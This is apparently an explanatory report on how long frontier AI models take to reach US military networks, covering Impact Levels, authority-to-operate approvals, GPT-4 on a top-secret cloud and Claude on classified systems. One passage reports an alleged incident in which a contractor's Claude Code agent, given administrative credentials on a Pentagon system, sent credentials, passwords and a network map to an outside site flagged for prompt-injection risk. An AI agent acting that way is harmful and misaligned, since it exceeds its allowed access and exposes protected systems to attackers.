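# The lag from frontier AI model release to operational military use, 2024 to 2026

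## What the lag is and the networks a model must reach

The lag from frontier model release to military use is the time between the day a commercial AI laboratory releases a new model to ordinary customers and the day armed forces use it in their work, for example in an intelligence cell or on an air operations staff. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It can summarize a stack of reports or draft a plan from written instructions.

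Many defense officials and analysts say the lag lasts years. They claim that militaries turn new AI into fighting power much more slowly than laboratories produce it, so a country can lead the world in AI and still fight with old software. In *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) names the federal security approval process as the main barrier to getting American technology to American troops.

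The years from 2024 to 2026 offer a test of the claim. Laboratories replaced their leading models every few months, and the United States armed forces adopted several of them on both unclassified and classified networks, often with a dated public announcement. Frequent releases also make delays more harmful. A two-year delay may do little harm to a payroll program, but it leaves a language model several generations behind. The Pentagon's leadership now wants new models within 30 days of their public release.

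### Networks and Impact Levels

The Pentagon separates its networks by the classification of the information they carry. Unclassified work runs on NIPRNet, which also connects most of the department to the internet. Secret material runs on SIPRNet. Top-secret material is kept off both networks, and much of it belongs to the intelligence agencies, which offer their own approved cloud services.

The Pentagon grades data for commercial cloud services on a scale of Impact Levels (IL). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the security rules for these services, defines the levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

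| Level | Data it covers | How defense users connect |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public data and unclassified data of low sensitivity | Internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy requires agencies to protect | Mostly NIPRNet |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems | Mostly NIPRNet |
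| IL6 | Classified data up to secret | SIPRNet or approved private circuits |

The numbering has gaps because DISA once had six levels and merged levels 1 and 3 into others, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*. The border between IL4 and IL5 is less clear than it looks in the table, because it depends on whether a system counts as a "national security system", and Carroll finds that different offices interpret that phrase differently. Program managers often build to IL5 from the start because moving up midway costs more.

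Official announcements in 2026 also mention an "IL7", but DISA's scale stops at secret and has no such level. A May 2026 War Department release about agreements with eight technology companies lists IL7 beside IL6 and defines neither. (The War Department is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department; a formal change of name would need an act of Congress.) Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Oracle, one of the eight, lists its government services as IL2, 4, 5 and 6 and then names top secret and special access programs separately. Judging from this usage, "IL7" most likely means top secret and the compartments around it, so a date attached to "IL7" does not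 show exactly which network a model reached.

### Installing a model on an air-gapped network

Ordinarily, ChatGPT and Claude run in data centers, where they receive customers' prompts over the internet and send back answers. An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet, so the model has to be installed inside it. That requires the weights (the very large file of learned numbers that makes up the model), the software that runs them, and enough specialized chips to serve many users at once.

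DISA's rules for secret data (IL6) lead to the same arrangement. A cloud company must run the service entirely on dedicated infrastructure, separate from everything else it operates. Only a company under contract to a federal department may offer the service. DISA expects the dedicated service to be "an exact or close copy" of the company's commercial one.

When a laboratory puts a better version on its public service, customers get it the next time they open the application. The separate copy on the secret network stays the same until someone brings in a replacement, loads it and tests it. A military network can therefore hold a useful frontier model that is still two versions behind the public one. The version gap is the difference between the version on a military network and the best public version on the same day. It can reopen a week after a successful installation.

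Testing adds work. Carroll describes contractors who keep an unclassified replica of a classified system, where they develop and test updates before moving them to the classified one. The replica needs its own security approval.

### Who does the work

Laboratories such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI train the models. Few of them own data centers that can hold secret data, so they depend on cloud providers that do, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Palantir, a software contractor, works as an integrator, building the applications that analysts and commanders use and connecting other companies' models to them. Its best-known product for the Pentagon is the Maven Smart System, a platform for command and control, battlefield awareness and combining intelligence from many sources. Breaking Defense noted that Claude was already in use on classified networks as part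 of Palantir's Maven tools when the Pentagon signed its May 2026 agreements.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the use of AI across the Defense Department and houses the Maven program. The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order changed no existing AI regulation, and Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said its programs would continue uninterrupted. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now lists only two leadership posts and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven, which leaves outsiders with less information for dating deployments than before.

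### Authority to operate

A Pentagon system may not begin operating until an official has reviewed its security risk, accepted it, and signed an authority to operate (ATO). A commercial cloud service goes through two rounds of approval, and only the second ends in an ATO for a particular use.

In the first round, DISA decides whether the service is safe enough to hold defense data. Above IL2, the company needs a sponsor inside the Defense Department. An accredited outside firm then tests the service against FedRAMP, the government-wide security standard for cloud products, and against the Pentagon's additional requirements. DISA's assessors review the findings and write up the risk, and DISA's authorizing official signs a provisional authorization. The authorization covers one service at a stated level rather than the whole company, and an AI application running on an accredited cloud still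 needs its own.

The second round belongs to the "mission owner", the program office that wants to use the service. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) makes that office responsible for choosing an approved service and for securing whatever it builds on top. The office then goes through the Risk Management Framework, a process that DoD (2022) sets out in seven steps:

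1. The organization assigns roles, and the authorizing official fixes the boundary of the system under review.
2. The system's owner describes it and rates the harm that would follow if its data leaked, changed or became unavailable.
3. The owner selects security controls, which are individual requirements such as encryption, logging or limits on who may log in.
4. The owner and its contractors put the controls in place and document them.
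5. A control assessor tests whether the controls work and reports the weaknesses.
6. The authorizing official weighs the remaining risk and approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses. The official can also permit testing only.
7. The owner and the assessor keep watching the system for as long as it runs.

A contractor may do the testing in step five, but a government employee must sign in step six, and few people can do so. Authorizing officials are often generals or civilians of equal rank, and Carroll writes that one official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff. They also have reason to be careful, because they are legally accountable for breaches while nobody holds them accountable for late delivery.

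Parts of the process do not suit AI models. The national catalog contains more than 1,000 possible controls, several hundred of which apply to a typical military system, and most were written for conventional software. Assessors who know the paperwork seldom know how to examine a model's training data, and some of the documents they request make no sense for a neural network or cannot exist. Carroll gives a hypothetical example, based on practitioners' accounts, of a drone program whose engineers spend weeks translating between the language of the controls and that of machine learning.

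Inheritance makes fast approval possible. A program that builds on an accredited cloud does not have to prove again that the building is guarded or that the firewall works. According to Carroll, certain pre-approved platforms, including the Air Force's Platform One and Palantir's Foundry, can satisfy more than 80 percent of the required controls for applications designed to run on them. Under the Pentagon's instruction, software components and external services below the level of a full system need only a narrower assessment, not their own ATO. Read literally, this means a new language model can be added to a network either as the core of a new system, which must go through all seven steps, or as a replaceable part of a system that already has an ATO.

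The second route has limits. An ATO covers particular people using a system for a particular mission, so the same software can need a new one when another unit wants it for something else. Officials may accept each other's assessments, a practice called reciprocity, but they often prefer their own forms and controls and start over. Systems that handle the most closely held intelligence need a second ATO from an official authorized by the intelligence community. A program must also document any "significant" change to its software and may have to resubmit it, but no rule defines "significant" precisely. For now, the official concerned must judge whether a new version of a model counts.

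### How long approval takes

No official average exists. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories and found no benchmark for how long the whole process or any stage of it takes. Officials have instead given upper limits. According to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*, Stanley said in mid-2026 that an ATO can take up to two years, long enough for an AI model to go out of date before it reaches users. In April 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, announced a faster procedure to replace one that Air & Space Forces Magazine said took "months or years". Hunt (2025), drawing on experience of several approvals across the services, gives the same range in *The Pentagon’s software approval process is broken. Here’s how to fix it*.

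The longest figure is up to 36 months, for some of the 20 projects in a security firm's internal survey that Carroll cites. More than half of the 20 lost time waiting for passwords and access to government portals.

All of these people were arguing for reform when they gave their numbers, and Stanley was promoting AI agents that would do the paperwork. Nothing published shows that two years is typical, so it is best read as a bad case that insiders recognize. Some programs advertise an "ATO in a day" or a 90-day approval, but Carroll traces nearly all such claims to teams that had already built automation and relationships with officials, which first-time applicants lack. For newcomers, the first half of the process takes a disproportionate share of the time. Before the formal steps begin, a program can spend months looking for an official who has both the legal authority and the time to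 review it. One program faced a backlog of more than a year.

If that account is right, a laboratory whose model enters through an established platform should wait far less than one that arrives with a new system and no sponsor. Part of the disagreement over duration comes from people counting from different dates. Program managers count from the contract award, contractors from the day they receive clear requirements, and authorizing officials from the day they receive a complete file. The same approval can therefore take two years by the program manager's count and a few weeks by the authorizing official's.

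## How to measure the lag: availability, accreditation and mission use

People measure the lag between different dates, so a figure for it means little without a defined start and end. The natural start is public release. People disagree more about the end. A company may count to the press release for its military product, while a commander may count until the staff can rely on the model in an operation.

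### The events in a model's path

| Event | What has happened | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Ordinary customers can use the model version | The laboratory's announcement |
| Contract or agreement | A defense organization and a supplier have agreed on terms | Contract notice, press release |
| Announcement of a military offering | A company or the Pentagon has promised the model to defense users | Press release, speech |
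| Accreditation | An official has decided that the system may handle data of a stated sensitivity | Authorization memo, company statement |
| First availability | Some defense users can open the model on a government network | Launch notice, users' accounts |
| Wide availability | Everyone eligible in a service or department can open it | Department-wide notice or order |
| First documented mission use | Staff have used the model's output in planning, intelligence or combat, and a record of it exists | Testimony, leak, press report |
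| Routine mission use | Staff do so as a matter of course | Orders, training material, repeated reports |

The order can vary. The Pentagon can sign a contract before the laboratory has trained the model it will deliver, and an official can issue an interim authority to test, which lets a trial begin before full approval. Accreditation normally comes before availability, with further steps in between. According to DISA's briefing slides, *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024), an office that wants to use an authorized cloud service must still register its use, get permission to connect and grant its own approval.

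Mission use excludes office work and trials, but it does not require the model to control anything. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, describes Claude there as a chatbot sitting on top of existing software, with no connection to "effectors", a military term that covers weapons. If an analyst briefs a commander from a model's summary of intelligence reports, that still counts as mission use.

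Exercises are harder to classify. According to Military Times, the Pentagon told Congress in May 2026 that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had produced a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. They used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide portal for commercial AI. The Pentagon said such an order traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The writers did real planning work, but no real operation depended on the result, so the case fits better under trials than mission use.

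### Who benefits from an early date

Most of the dates come from officials and suppliers, who benefit when the date is early. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the CDAO to set measures of deployment speed for its priority projects and report them every month to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). This gives officials a standing reason to call a model deployed as soon as they can. Suppliers have a commercial reason to do the same, because the strategy requires vendors to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, which "shall be a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition", as quoted in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

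Announcement dates are the easiest to find, but they are easily mistaken for launch dates. The Pentagon announced on February 9, 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. In mid-June, OpenAI was planning a July launch, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). ChatGPT went live on August 31, 203 days after the first announcement. Sources conflict on when xAI's Grok launched. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described Grok in February as the second model to join the portal, but Military Times dates its launch to August 31, the same day as ChatGPT's. MeriTalk probably mistook an announcement for a launch. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in January that another model company would be joining, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

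Accreditation dates are less open to interpretation because an official signs a document, but outsiders seldom see it. The Cyber Exchange (2025) list of authorized cloud services gives each service's provider, Impact Level and status, but not its approval date or the AI models that run on it. Researchers usually have to rely on the supplier for both.

### Lags and version gaps

Each lag is one date minus another, for a single model version:

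- accreditation lag = date of accreditation − date of public release
- availability lag = date of first availability − date of public release
- mission-use lag = date of first mission use − date of public release

The mission-use lag is also a sum of stages:

mission-use lag = (accreditation − release) + (availability − accreditation) + (first mission use − availability)

Dividing the lag into stages helps to locate a delay. If the last stage, from accreditation to mission use, is the longest, users had the model but were not yet applying it to missions, so a faster security review would have saved little time. A stage can have a negative length if people use a model before anyone approves it.

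The version gap describes a network on a given day:

version gap in months = release date of the best public version − release date of the deployed version

version gap in points = benchmark score of the best public version − benchmark score of the deployed version

Months are easy to count but are a poor measure of the capability users miss. A six-month lag may make almost no difference to them if no laboratory released a much better model in that time. The gap in benchmark scores between the model in use and the best model is a closer measure, though it depends on the benchmark. The comparison must specify whether "best" means the best model from the same laboratory or from any laboratory. Published scores are normally for the public version, and a government version with different settings or tools may perform differently.

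Even when the lag is short, the gap between the installed model and the newest one can become large, because newer models keep coming out until someone replaces the installed one. Pentagon leaders have complained about this gap in particular. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a statement that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

### An invented example

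In this invented example, a laboratory releases a model called Heron 1 on January 1 of Year 1. The model then reaches a secret military network.

| Event (invented) | Date | Time since public release |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | January 15, Year 1 | 2 weeks |
| Announcement of a military offering | February 1, Year 1 | 1 month |
| Accreditation | July 1, Year 1 | 6 months |
| First availability, to 200 analysts | August 1, Year 1 | 7 months |
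| Wide availability | December 1, Year 1 | 11 months |
| First documented mission use | March 1, Year 2 | 14 months |
| Routine mission use | September 1, Year 2 | 20 months |

Six months passed before the model was accredited, another month before the first analysts could open it, and another seven before somebody used it on a mission. Half of the 14 months therefore came after analysts first had access. These stages are more informative than a Pentagon spokesperson's claim that the military acted within two weeks or a critic's claim that it took well over a year, though both claims would be true.

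Meanwhile, the laboratory releases Heron 2 on June 1 of Year 1 and Heron 3 on December 1. The secret network still runs Heron 1 on March 1 of Year 2, the day of the first mission use, so the version gap is 11 months. If Heron 1 scores 50 on a benchmark and Heron 3 scores 70, the gap is also 20 points. A contractor closes the gap on April 1 by replacing Heron 1 with Heron 3. On May 1 the laboratory releases Heron 4, and the gap becomes five months.

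The last row of the table now needs a correction. By September of Year 2 the analysts are using Heron 3, which came out nine months earlier. The 20 months measure how long the military took to start using the Heron family routinely, not the age of the model in use.

### Product names and updates

Announcements often name the product but not the model version. For example, Military Times describes the features of ChatGPT Mil, the government version of ChatGPT that opened on GenAI.mil in August 2026, but does not identify the model behind it. The lag is three years and nine months if counted from ChatGPT's first public release in November 2022, but might be only a few weeks if counted from the newest model on OpenAI's public service. Neither number measures how long a particular model took to arrive, so the lag should stay blank when the version is unknown, even if the launch date is reliable.

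Guessing the model version can produce large errors. A reporter who learned of the Heron mission in March of Year 2 and assumed that the analysts had the current model would report a lag of three months instead of the true 14.

First installations should also be measured separately from updates. A new cloud service has to pass DISA's full review, and the sponsor must lend at least two people to the review team, according to DISA's slides. Once the service is authorized, other offices can reuse the security evidence, and DISA continues its oversight through monthly monitoring and annual assessments. A new model on the same service may therefore avoid much of the original work. In the invented history, Heron 1 took seven months to reach its first users and Heron 3 took four.

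Mixing first installations with updates can create a false trend. If the early records are mostly first installations and the later ones mostly updates, the average lag will fall even if neither has become faster. Updates still take effort. According to Military Times, a former defense official told Defense One that preparing frontier models for GenAI.mil involves security testing with DISA and the National Security Agency. If each new version has to repeat all the testing, updates will save less time than the reuse of paperwork suggests.

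### Accreditation and user counts are not use

In its slides, DISA calls the provisional authorization a "pre-acquisition" approval because it qualifies a service before any defense office has bought it. An older DISA notice states that the authorization does not endorse the service as suitable for any particular requirement. A cloud service can therefore be accredited for years without any military users. Even a service with military users may not provide them with a language model. For example, the authorized service that Cyber Exchange lists for Amazon's secret region provides infrastructure, meaning computing and storage where customers install their own software.

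An approval date is weak evidence of how careful the approval was. The DoD Inspector General (2023) examined five systems in the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps that used commercial cloud services. All the cloud services had the proper authorizations, but the officials responsible for the five systems had not reviewed all the documents they needed to judge the risks. A fast accreditation may reflect either an efficient office or a superficial review.

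User counts come closer to measuring use, but they depend on how a user is defined. "Unique users" normally means everyone who has opened a service at least once, so the total keeps rising even if most of them never return. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, reported that the Pentagon had 1.5 million AI users in total in May 2026. About three weeks later, Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, gave the same figure for GenAI.mil's daily users. It is safer to treat 1.5 million as the total, especially since Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, put the portal's heavy users far below that number in September.

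Orders can be better evidence than user totals of when a tool became widely available. A Navy memorandum of January 2026 made GenAI.mil the required generative AI platform for sensitive unclassified work and set an April 30 deadline for commands to move to it, according to Military Times. The Navy therefore expected the portal to be in general service by that date. The Pentagon would have to publish activity for each model separately to show use of a particular one, since a person who opens GenAI.mil may choose Gemini and never use ChatGPT.

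### Unfinished cases

Some models will still be awaiting approval when a researcher collects the dates. Leaving them out usually understates the lag, because they tend to be the slow ones. Suppose five hypothetical models need approval for the same network. Three were approved after two, four and six months, and the other two have been pending for 10 and 14 months. The three approved models took four months on average. Including the pending models raises the average to at least 7.2 months, and it will keep rising until they are approved. The median of the five is six months, however long the last two take.

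When a patient is still alive at the end of a trial, medical researchers keep the patient in the data and record how long they have survived so far. By the same method, the correct entry for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil on July 1, 2026 would have been "at least 142 days since the announcement".

Lag figures for recent releases are especially misleading. A model released three months ago can only have a completed lag of three months or less, so a list of recent successes will make the military look fast whatever the real trend is. Announcements add to the bias because companies publicize models that reach a network and have little reason to publicize rejected applications.

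Some models will never reach military networks. In the invented example, the network skipped Heron 2, and it would make no sense to keep counting its waiting time after Heron 3 replaced it. A ban can also end the wait. The Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain in March 2026, which closed the normal route for later versions. A useful record would mark such models as skipped or barred, with the date, and still count them among the models the military could have adopted.

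### Mission use on classified networks

Outsiders learn about classified use from leaks or from officials who want to praise it. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude during the 2026 strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Telegraph India's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a ‘supply-chain risk’* attributes its account of Claude's support for operations in Iran to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. These reports are good evidence that mission use had begun by a certain date, but they are little help in dating its start.

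The developer may not know the date of first use either. After the January 2026 raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic called the question routine, while the Pentagon and Palantir saw it as a possible threat to their access. Either way, a developer that has to ask a contractor whether its model was used cannot be expected to publish a reliable date of first use.

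Availability dates taken from announcements are often too early, which makes the lag look short. The first documented mission use often makes the lag look too long, because earlier use may have gone unreported. If a report is accurate, its date sets an upper limit on the true mission-use lag. The relevant date is when the operation took place, which may be weeks or months before the article about it.

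Routine use is even harder to establish, because a single leaked example could be an experiment by an enthusiastic staff. Some of the better evidence is how hard a model is to remove. Olson writes that Claude was embedded so deeply in the Pentagon's systems that replacing it would take months. This suggests people had built regular work around the model, though software can also be hard to remove when few people use it.

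### Unofficial use

Service members and contractors can use a commercial model before anyone approves it. If one of them pastes a work document into a public chatbot on the day of a release, the lag for that use is zero. Such use indicates some demand and shows that a model can be useful before the approval process has finished. But the military has not yet integrated the model, because no official has accepted the risk and no commander can plan around a tool that the security office may shut off at any time.

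Vittoria Elliott reported in WIRED on October 29, 2026, citing unnamed sources, that a contractor at the consulting company Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code account to a Pentagon system. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which can write and run software with little supervision. The agent allegedly ran there for about two months, according to two summaries of the WIRED report, Constantin's *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). Several intelligence agencies use the system, which runs on NIPRNet, the unclassified network, and holds controlled unclassified information.

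WIRED's sources said the contractor gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The credentials gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent then appears to have sent the credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged that site as high-risk because a flaw there could let attackers feed instructions to a coding agent and steal credentials. No public evidence shows that anyone exploited the flaw in this incident, and WIRED found no indication that hackers reached a classified system.

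An Accenture spokesperson told WIRED that the allegations were "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that the company had met its legal and contractual obligations. Accenture did not name the investigators or clarify whether it was denying that the agent had connected to the system and sent the data. The Pentagon declined to comment on its networks. The sources also said that Accenture did not initially report the incident to the government. Defense contractors must report qualifying incidents within 72 hours, but IBTimes UK points out that it is not publicly established whether that rule applied.

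The later articles repeat WIRED's sources, so they do not corroborate the story independently. Even if every detail is right, the lag cannot be calculated, because the accounts give no model version and The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) gives the timing only as earlier in the year, which could be before or after the March exclusion of Claude. Writing code for the system also would not count as mission use. The case belongs in a separate record of alleged unofficial use. It is also a reason not to treat all of the official lag as waste, because security reviewers spend part of that time checking which credentials a program holds and where it can send data.

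## GPT-4 on the top-secret cloud, 2023 to 2025

GPT-4 is the first frontier model whose path onto a classified American network is well dated. OpenAI released it on March 14, 2023. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, switched on a copy inside a top-secret cloud on May 2, 2024, and announced approval for wider use there on January 16, 2025. By then Microsoft was advertising a newer model, GPT-4o, so the lag depends on which model and event one counts.

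### Queries to the commercial cloud

Government customers could use GPT-4 long before anyone installed it on a classified network. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Offers OpenAI's GPT-4 Model to US Government Customers* (2023) dates the first offer to June 7, 2023, 85 days after public release. Users of Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for public agencies, could send questions to GPT-4, which still ran in Microsoft's commercial data centers. Microsoft said that an agency's files stayed in Azure Government and only the queries went to those data centers, encrypted and over Microsoft's own cables. It advised customers to apply to have logging turned off so that no record remained, and told them not to train the model on controlled unclassified information. Each agency still needed its own authority to operate.

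The Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's library of government-funded research, planned to be one of the first users. In DefenseScoop's *AI models will soon be trained with data from Pentagon's technical information hub*, a department spokesperson said the service gave the Pentagon "parity with commercial offerings previously unreachable". That may have been true for a researcher with unclassified papers, but not for an intelligence analyst on an air-gapped network, because queries cannot leave it.

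The following winter, Microsoft opened the service inside Azure Government itself for unclassified work. According to FedScoop's *Microsoft makes Azure OpenAI service available in government cloud platform*, a Microsoft executive said more than 100 agencies had deployed the commercial version and most wanted it in the government cloud. In *Azure OpenAI service is now available in Azure Government*, Microsoft said it would seek approval at IL4 and IL5 and promised to bring advanced AI to the highest classification levels "in the coming months".

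### The air-gapped copy

Katrina Manson of Bloomberg first reported the top-secret installation on May 7, 2024, in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*. She wrote that the service had gone live the previous Thursday, after 18 months of work that included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, told her that his team had been unsure how to do it when they started in 2022.

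Microsoft's 18 months of work before May 2024 began around November 2022, about four months before OpenAI released GPT-4. If Microsoft had started at the public release and taken just as long, the model would have arrived in September 2024.

The installed model was static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them. A language model learns during training, when its developer adjusts the weights. When a user asks it to summarize a report, the text enters a temporary working memory and the weights don't change, so the model retains nothing from the report for the next user. Chappell explained that "you don't want it to learn on the questions that you're asking" and then reveal the information. The danger is greater in an intelligence agency than in an ordinary office, because two analysts with top-secret clearances may not be allowed to read each other's files.

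Disconnecting the system from the internet protected it from outside attackers. Chappell said in DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) that anyone connected to the internet must constantly defend against people "probing and trying to wreak havoc".

He also told DefenseScoop that agencies could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but this is compatible with the description of the model as static if ordinary questions leave the weights unchanged and an agency can choose to train its own version. Microsoft described the service this way the following January.

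A static model has no information about events after its training. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of military technology at Lancaster University, raised this problem in The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023). At the time, ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021, and she asked how such a model would keep up with a war. Agencies can partly solve this by searching their own files and adding the relevant passages to each question, a technique called grounding. The answers then depend on how current the files are and how well the search works.

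Chappell said that about 10,000 people would "theoretically" be able to use the system. But on the day of the announcement, the intelligence community had yet to test and accredit it, and Pentagon staff could not use it for their work until that was done. Chappell declined to predict when accreditation would come, because the government controlled the process.

Defense One (2024) later reported incorrectly that security accreditation had taken 18 months, which would date the approval to May 2024, eight months too early. In Manson's account, Microsoft spent those 18 months building the system, and Fortune (2024) reported in late May that accreditation was still to come.

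### Approvals from IL4 to top secret

The approvals for Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service through which customers use OpenAI's models, came between August 2024 and February 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which handles images and audio as well as text, on May 13, 2024.

| Event | Date | Model named | Time since that model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries from Azure Government to the commercial cloud | June 7, 2023 | GPT-4 | 85 days |
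| Installation on the top-secret cloud | May 2, 2024 | GPT-4 | 415 days |
| FedRAMP High, the strictest civilian standard for unclassified data | August 12, 2024 | GPT-4o | 91 days |
| IL4 and IL5 | By September 3, 2024 | GPT-4o | At most 113 days |
| Top secret | January 16, 2025 | GPT-4o | 248 days |
| IL6 (secret) | Early February 2025 | None | Unknown |

Microsoft is the source for every approval in the table. The August and September dates come from *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024), the top-secret date from *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), and the IL6 date from *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025). In April 2025 the company dated the FedRAMP approval to September 2024, but its earlier post and DefenseScoop both dated it to August. It probably conflated that approval with the IL4 and IL5 ones.

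The same April post announced the IL6 approval about ten weeks after DISA granted it, so counting to the announcement date would overstate the lag.

The top-secret approval came a few weeks before the secret one. This was possible because different authorities make the two decisions, and a service does not need approval at the lower level first. DISA authorizes services for secret defense data, while the top-secret approval followed Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' own rules for accepting security risk.

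### Installation and accreditation lags

GPT-4's installation lag was 415 days, or about 13 and a half months. OpenAI had issued several updates under the GPT-4 name by May 2024, and it is unclear from the announcements which one Microsoft installed. If Microsoft installed a later update, the lag for that version was shorter.

The accreditation lag depends on which model is counted. The January 2025 approval came 248 days after the release of GPT-4o, the model that Microsoft gave as its example, and 674 days after the release of GPT-4. The longer figure is an accreditation lag for GPT-4 only if the approved service still included that model. It is also how long an intelligence officer who had wanted this kind of tool since GPT-4 came out waited for an approved one.

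GPT-4 was installed on the top-secret cloud 415 days after its release and approved 259 days later, a total of 22 months. More than 60 percent of the wait therefore came before the formal review of a working system. This is weak evidence against Carroll's view that security approval is the main barrier. Microsoft's engineers were building for a top-secret network from the start, so part of their time also went to security work, and nobody has published a breakdown.

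The 259 days are well under the two years Stanley gave as the upper limit for an authority to operate. Microsoft had advantages a newcomer would lack. It already ran the top-secret cloud, and the January approval covered 25 other products alongside Azure OpenAI.

GPT-4o came out 11 days after the top-secret copy of GPT-4 went live, but Microsoft could not announce an approved service that included it until eight months later. Later updates were much faster. On January 15, 2026, in *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure*, Microsoft offered classified users a model that OpenAI had released about five weeks earlier. However, GPT-5.2 was an update to an existing service, while GPT-4 was a first installation.

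### Microsoft's contract and OpenAI's ban

OpenAI had no Pentagon contract of its own until 2025, when it signed one that The Intercept (2026) values at up to $200 million. Its models could reach the department without one because Microsoft resold them on a cloud that defense offices were already buying. Microsoft's government cloud had held an IL5 authorization since 2017.

In one such purchase, US Africa Command bought cloud computing directly from Microsoft under the Pentagon's $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract. A procurement document of September 30, 2024, explaining the purchase and obtained by The Intercept (2024), shows that the command considered access to OpenAI's technology "essential" to its mission, although OpenAI was not the seller.

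OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications until January 10, 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on developing or using weapons, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). OpenAI told Army Technology that it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the old wording made it unclear whether such projects were allowed.

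OpenAI's ban does not seem to have delayed the Pentagon much. Microsoft began work on the air-gapped system about 14 months before OpenAI changed the policy, and the Pentagon's research library was preparing to try the models in June 2023, while the ban was in force. A month earlier, OpenAI had refused to tell The Intercept how it would enforce the rule against a military intelligence agency. The change may still have mattered commercially, because it let Microsoft announce a top-secret GPT-4 for defense users four months later without advertising a use that OpenAI's policy explicitly forbade.

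Enforcement would have been hard in any case, because OpenAI cannot monitor what agencies do with the model in the top-secret cloud. Under the terms Microsoft published in January 2025, prompts and answers stay inside that cloud and do not reach OpenAI. Suchman also saw a problem with the new wording, because a ban limited to weapons leaves room to support the command systems around them. Such a ban would allow a tool that sorts intelligence reports for a targeting staff.

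### What is known about use

No documented mission use of GPT-4 or GPT-4o on the top-secret cloud has come to light. DefenseScoop's article *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use in Microsoft's Azure cloud* described the May 2024 installation as a deployment for testing. Some agencies may well have used the service on real intelligence after January 2025, since it was approved for that purpose, but no date is public, so GPT-4's lag from release to mission use cannot be calculated.

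Microsoft's statements about use are mostly promotional. In *Azure OpenAI now authorized as a service at DoD IL4 and IL5* (2024), Wes Anderson, who ran the company's Defense Department business, asked readers to imagine commanders analyzing operational data in real time. He wrote that such scenarios "are realities" but did not name a unit that was doing this.

The named adopters were mostly contractors. In August 2024 Palantir and Microsoft announced that Palantir would be an early user of Azure OpenAI on the secret and top-secret clouds and would build GPT-4 into its own platform, once the government had accredited the services. Fortune (2024) wrote that the agencies "still need to bite". In March 2025 the contractor Scale AI said it was working with Microsoft on software to help the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific draft operations plans. In April Microsoft still described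 this as a project to develop and deploy the software.

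## Claude on classified networks, 2024 to 2025

Anthropic's Claude reached a secret-level American network in early November 2024. Three months earlier, Palantir had announced that it would be an early user of GPT-4 on Microsoft's classified clouds. But Palantir had Claude running in its own secret-level environment while Microsoft's service at that level was still awaiting approval. A senior Pentagon official later said the department had come to rely on a single model, and Anthropic's lawyers described Claude as the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

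### The first offer to intelligence agencies

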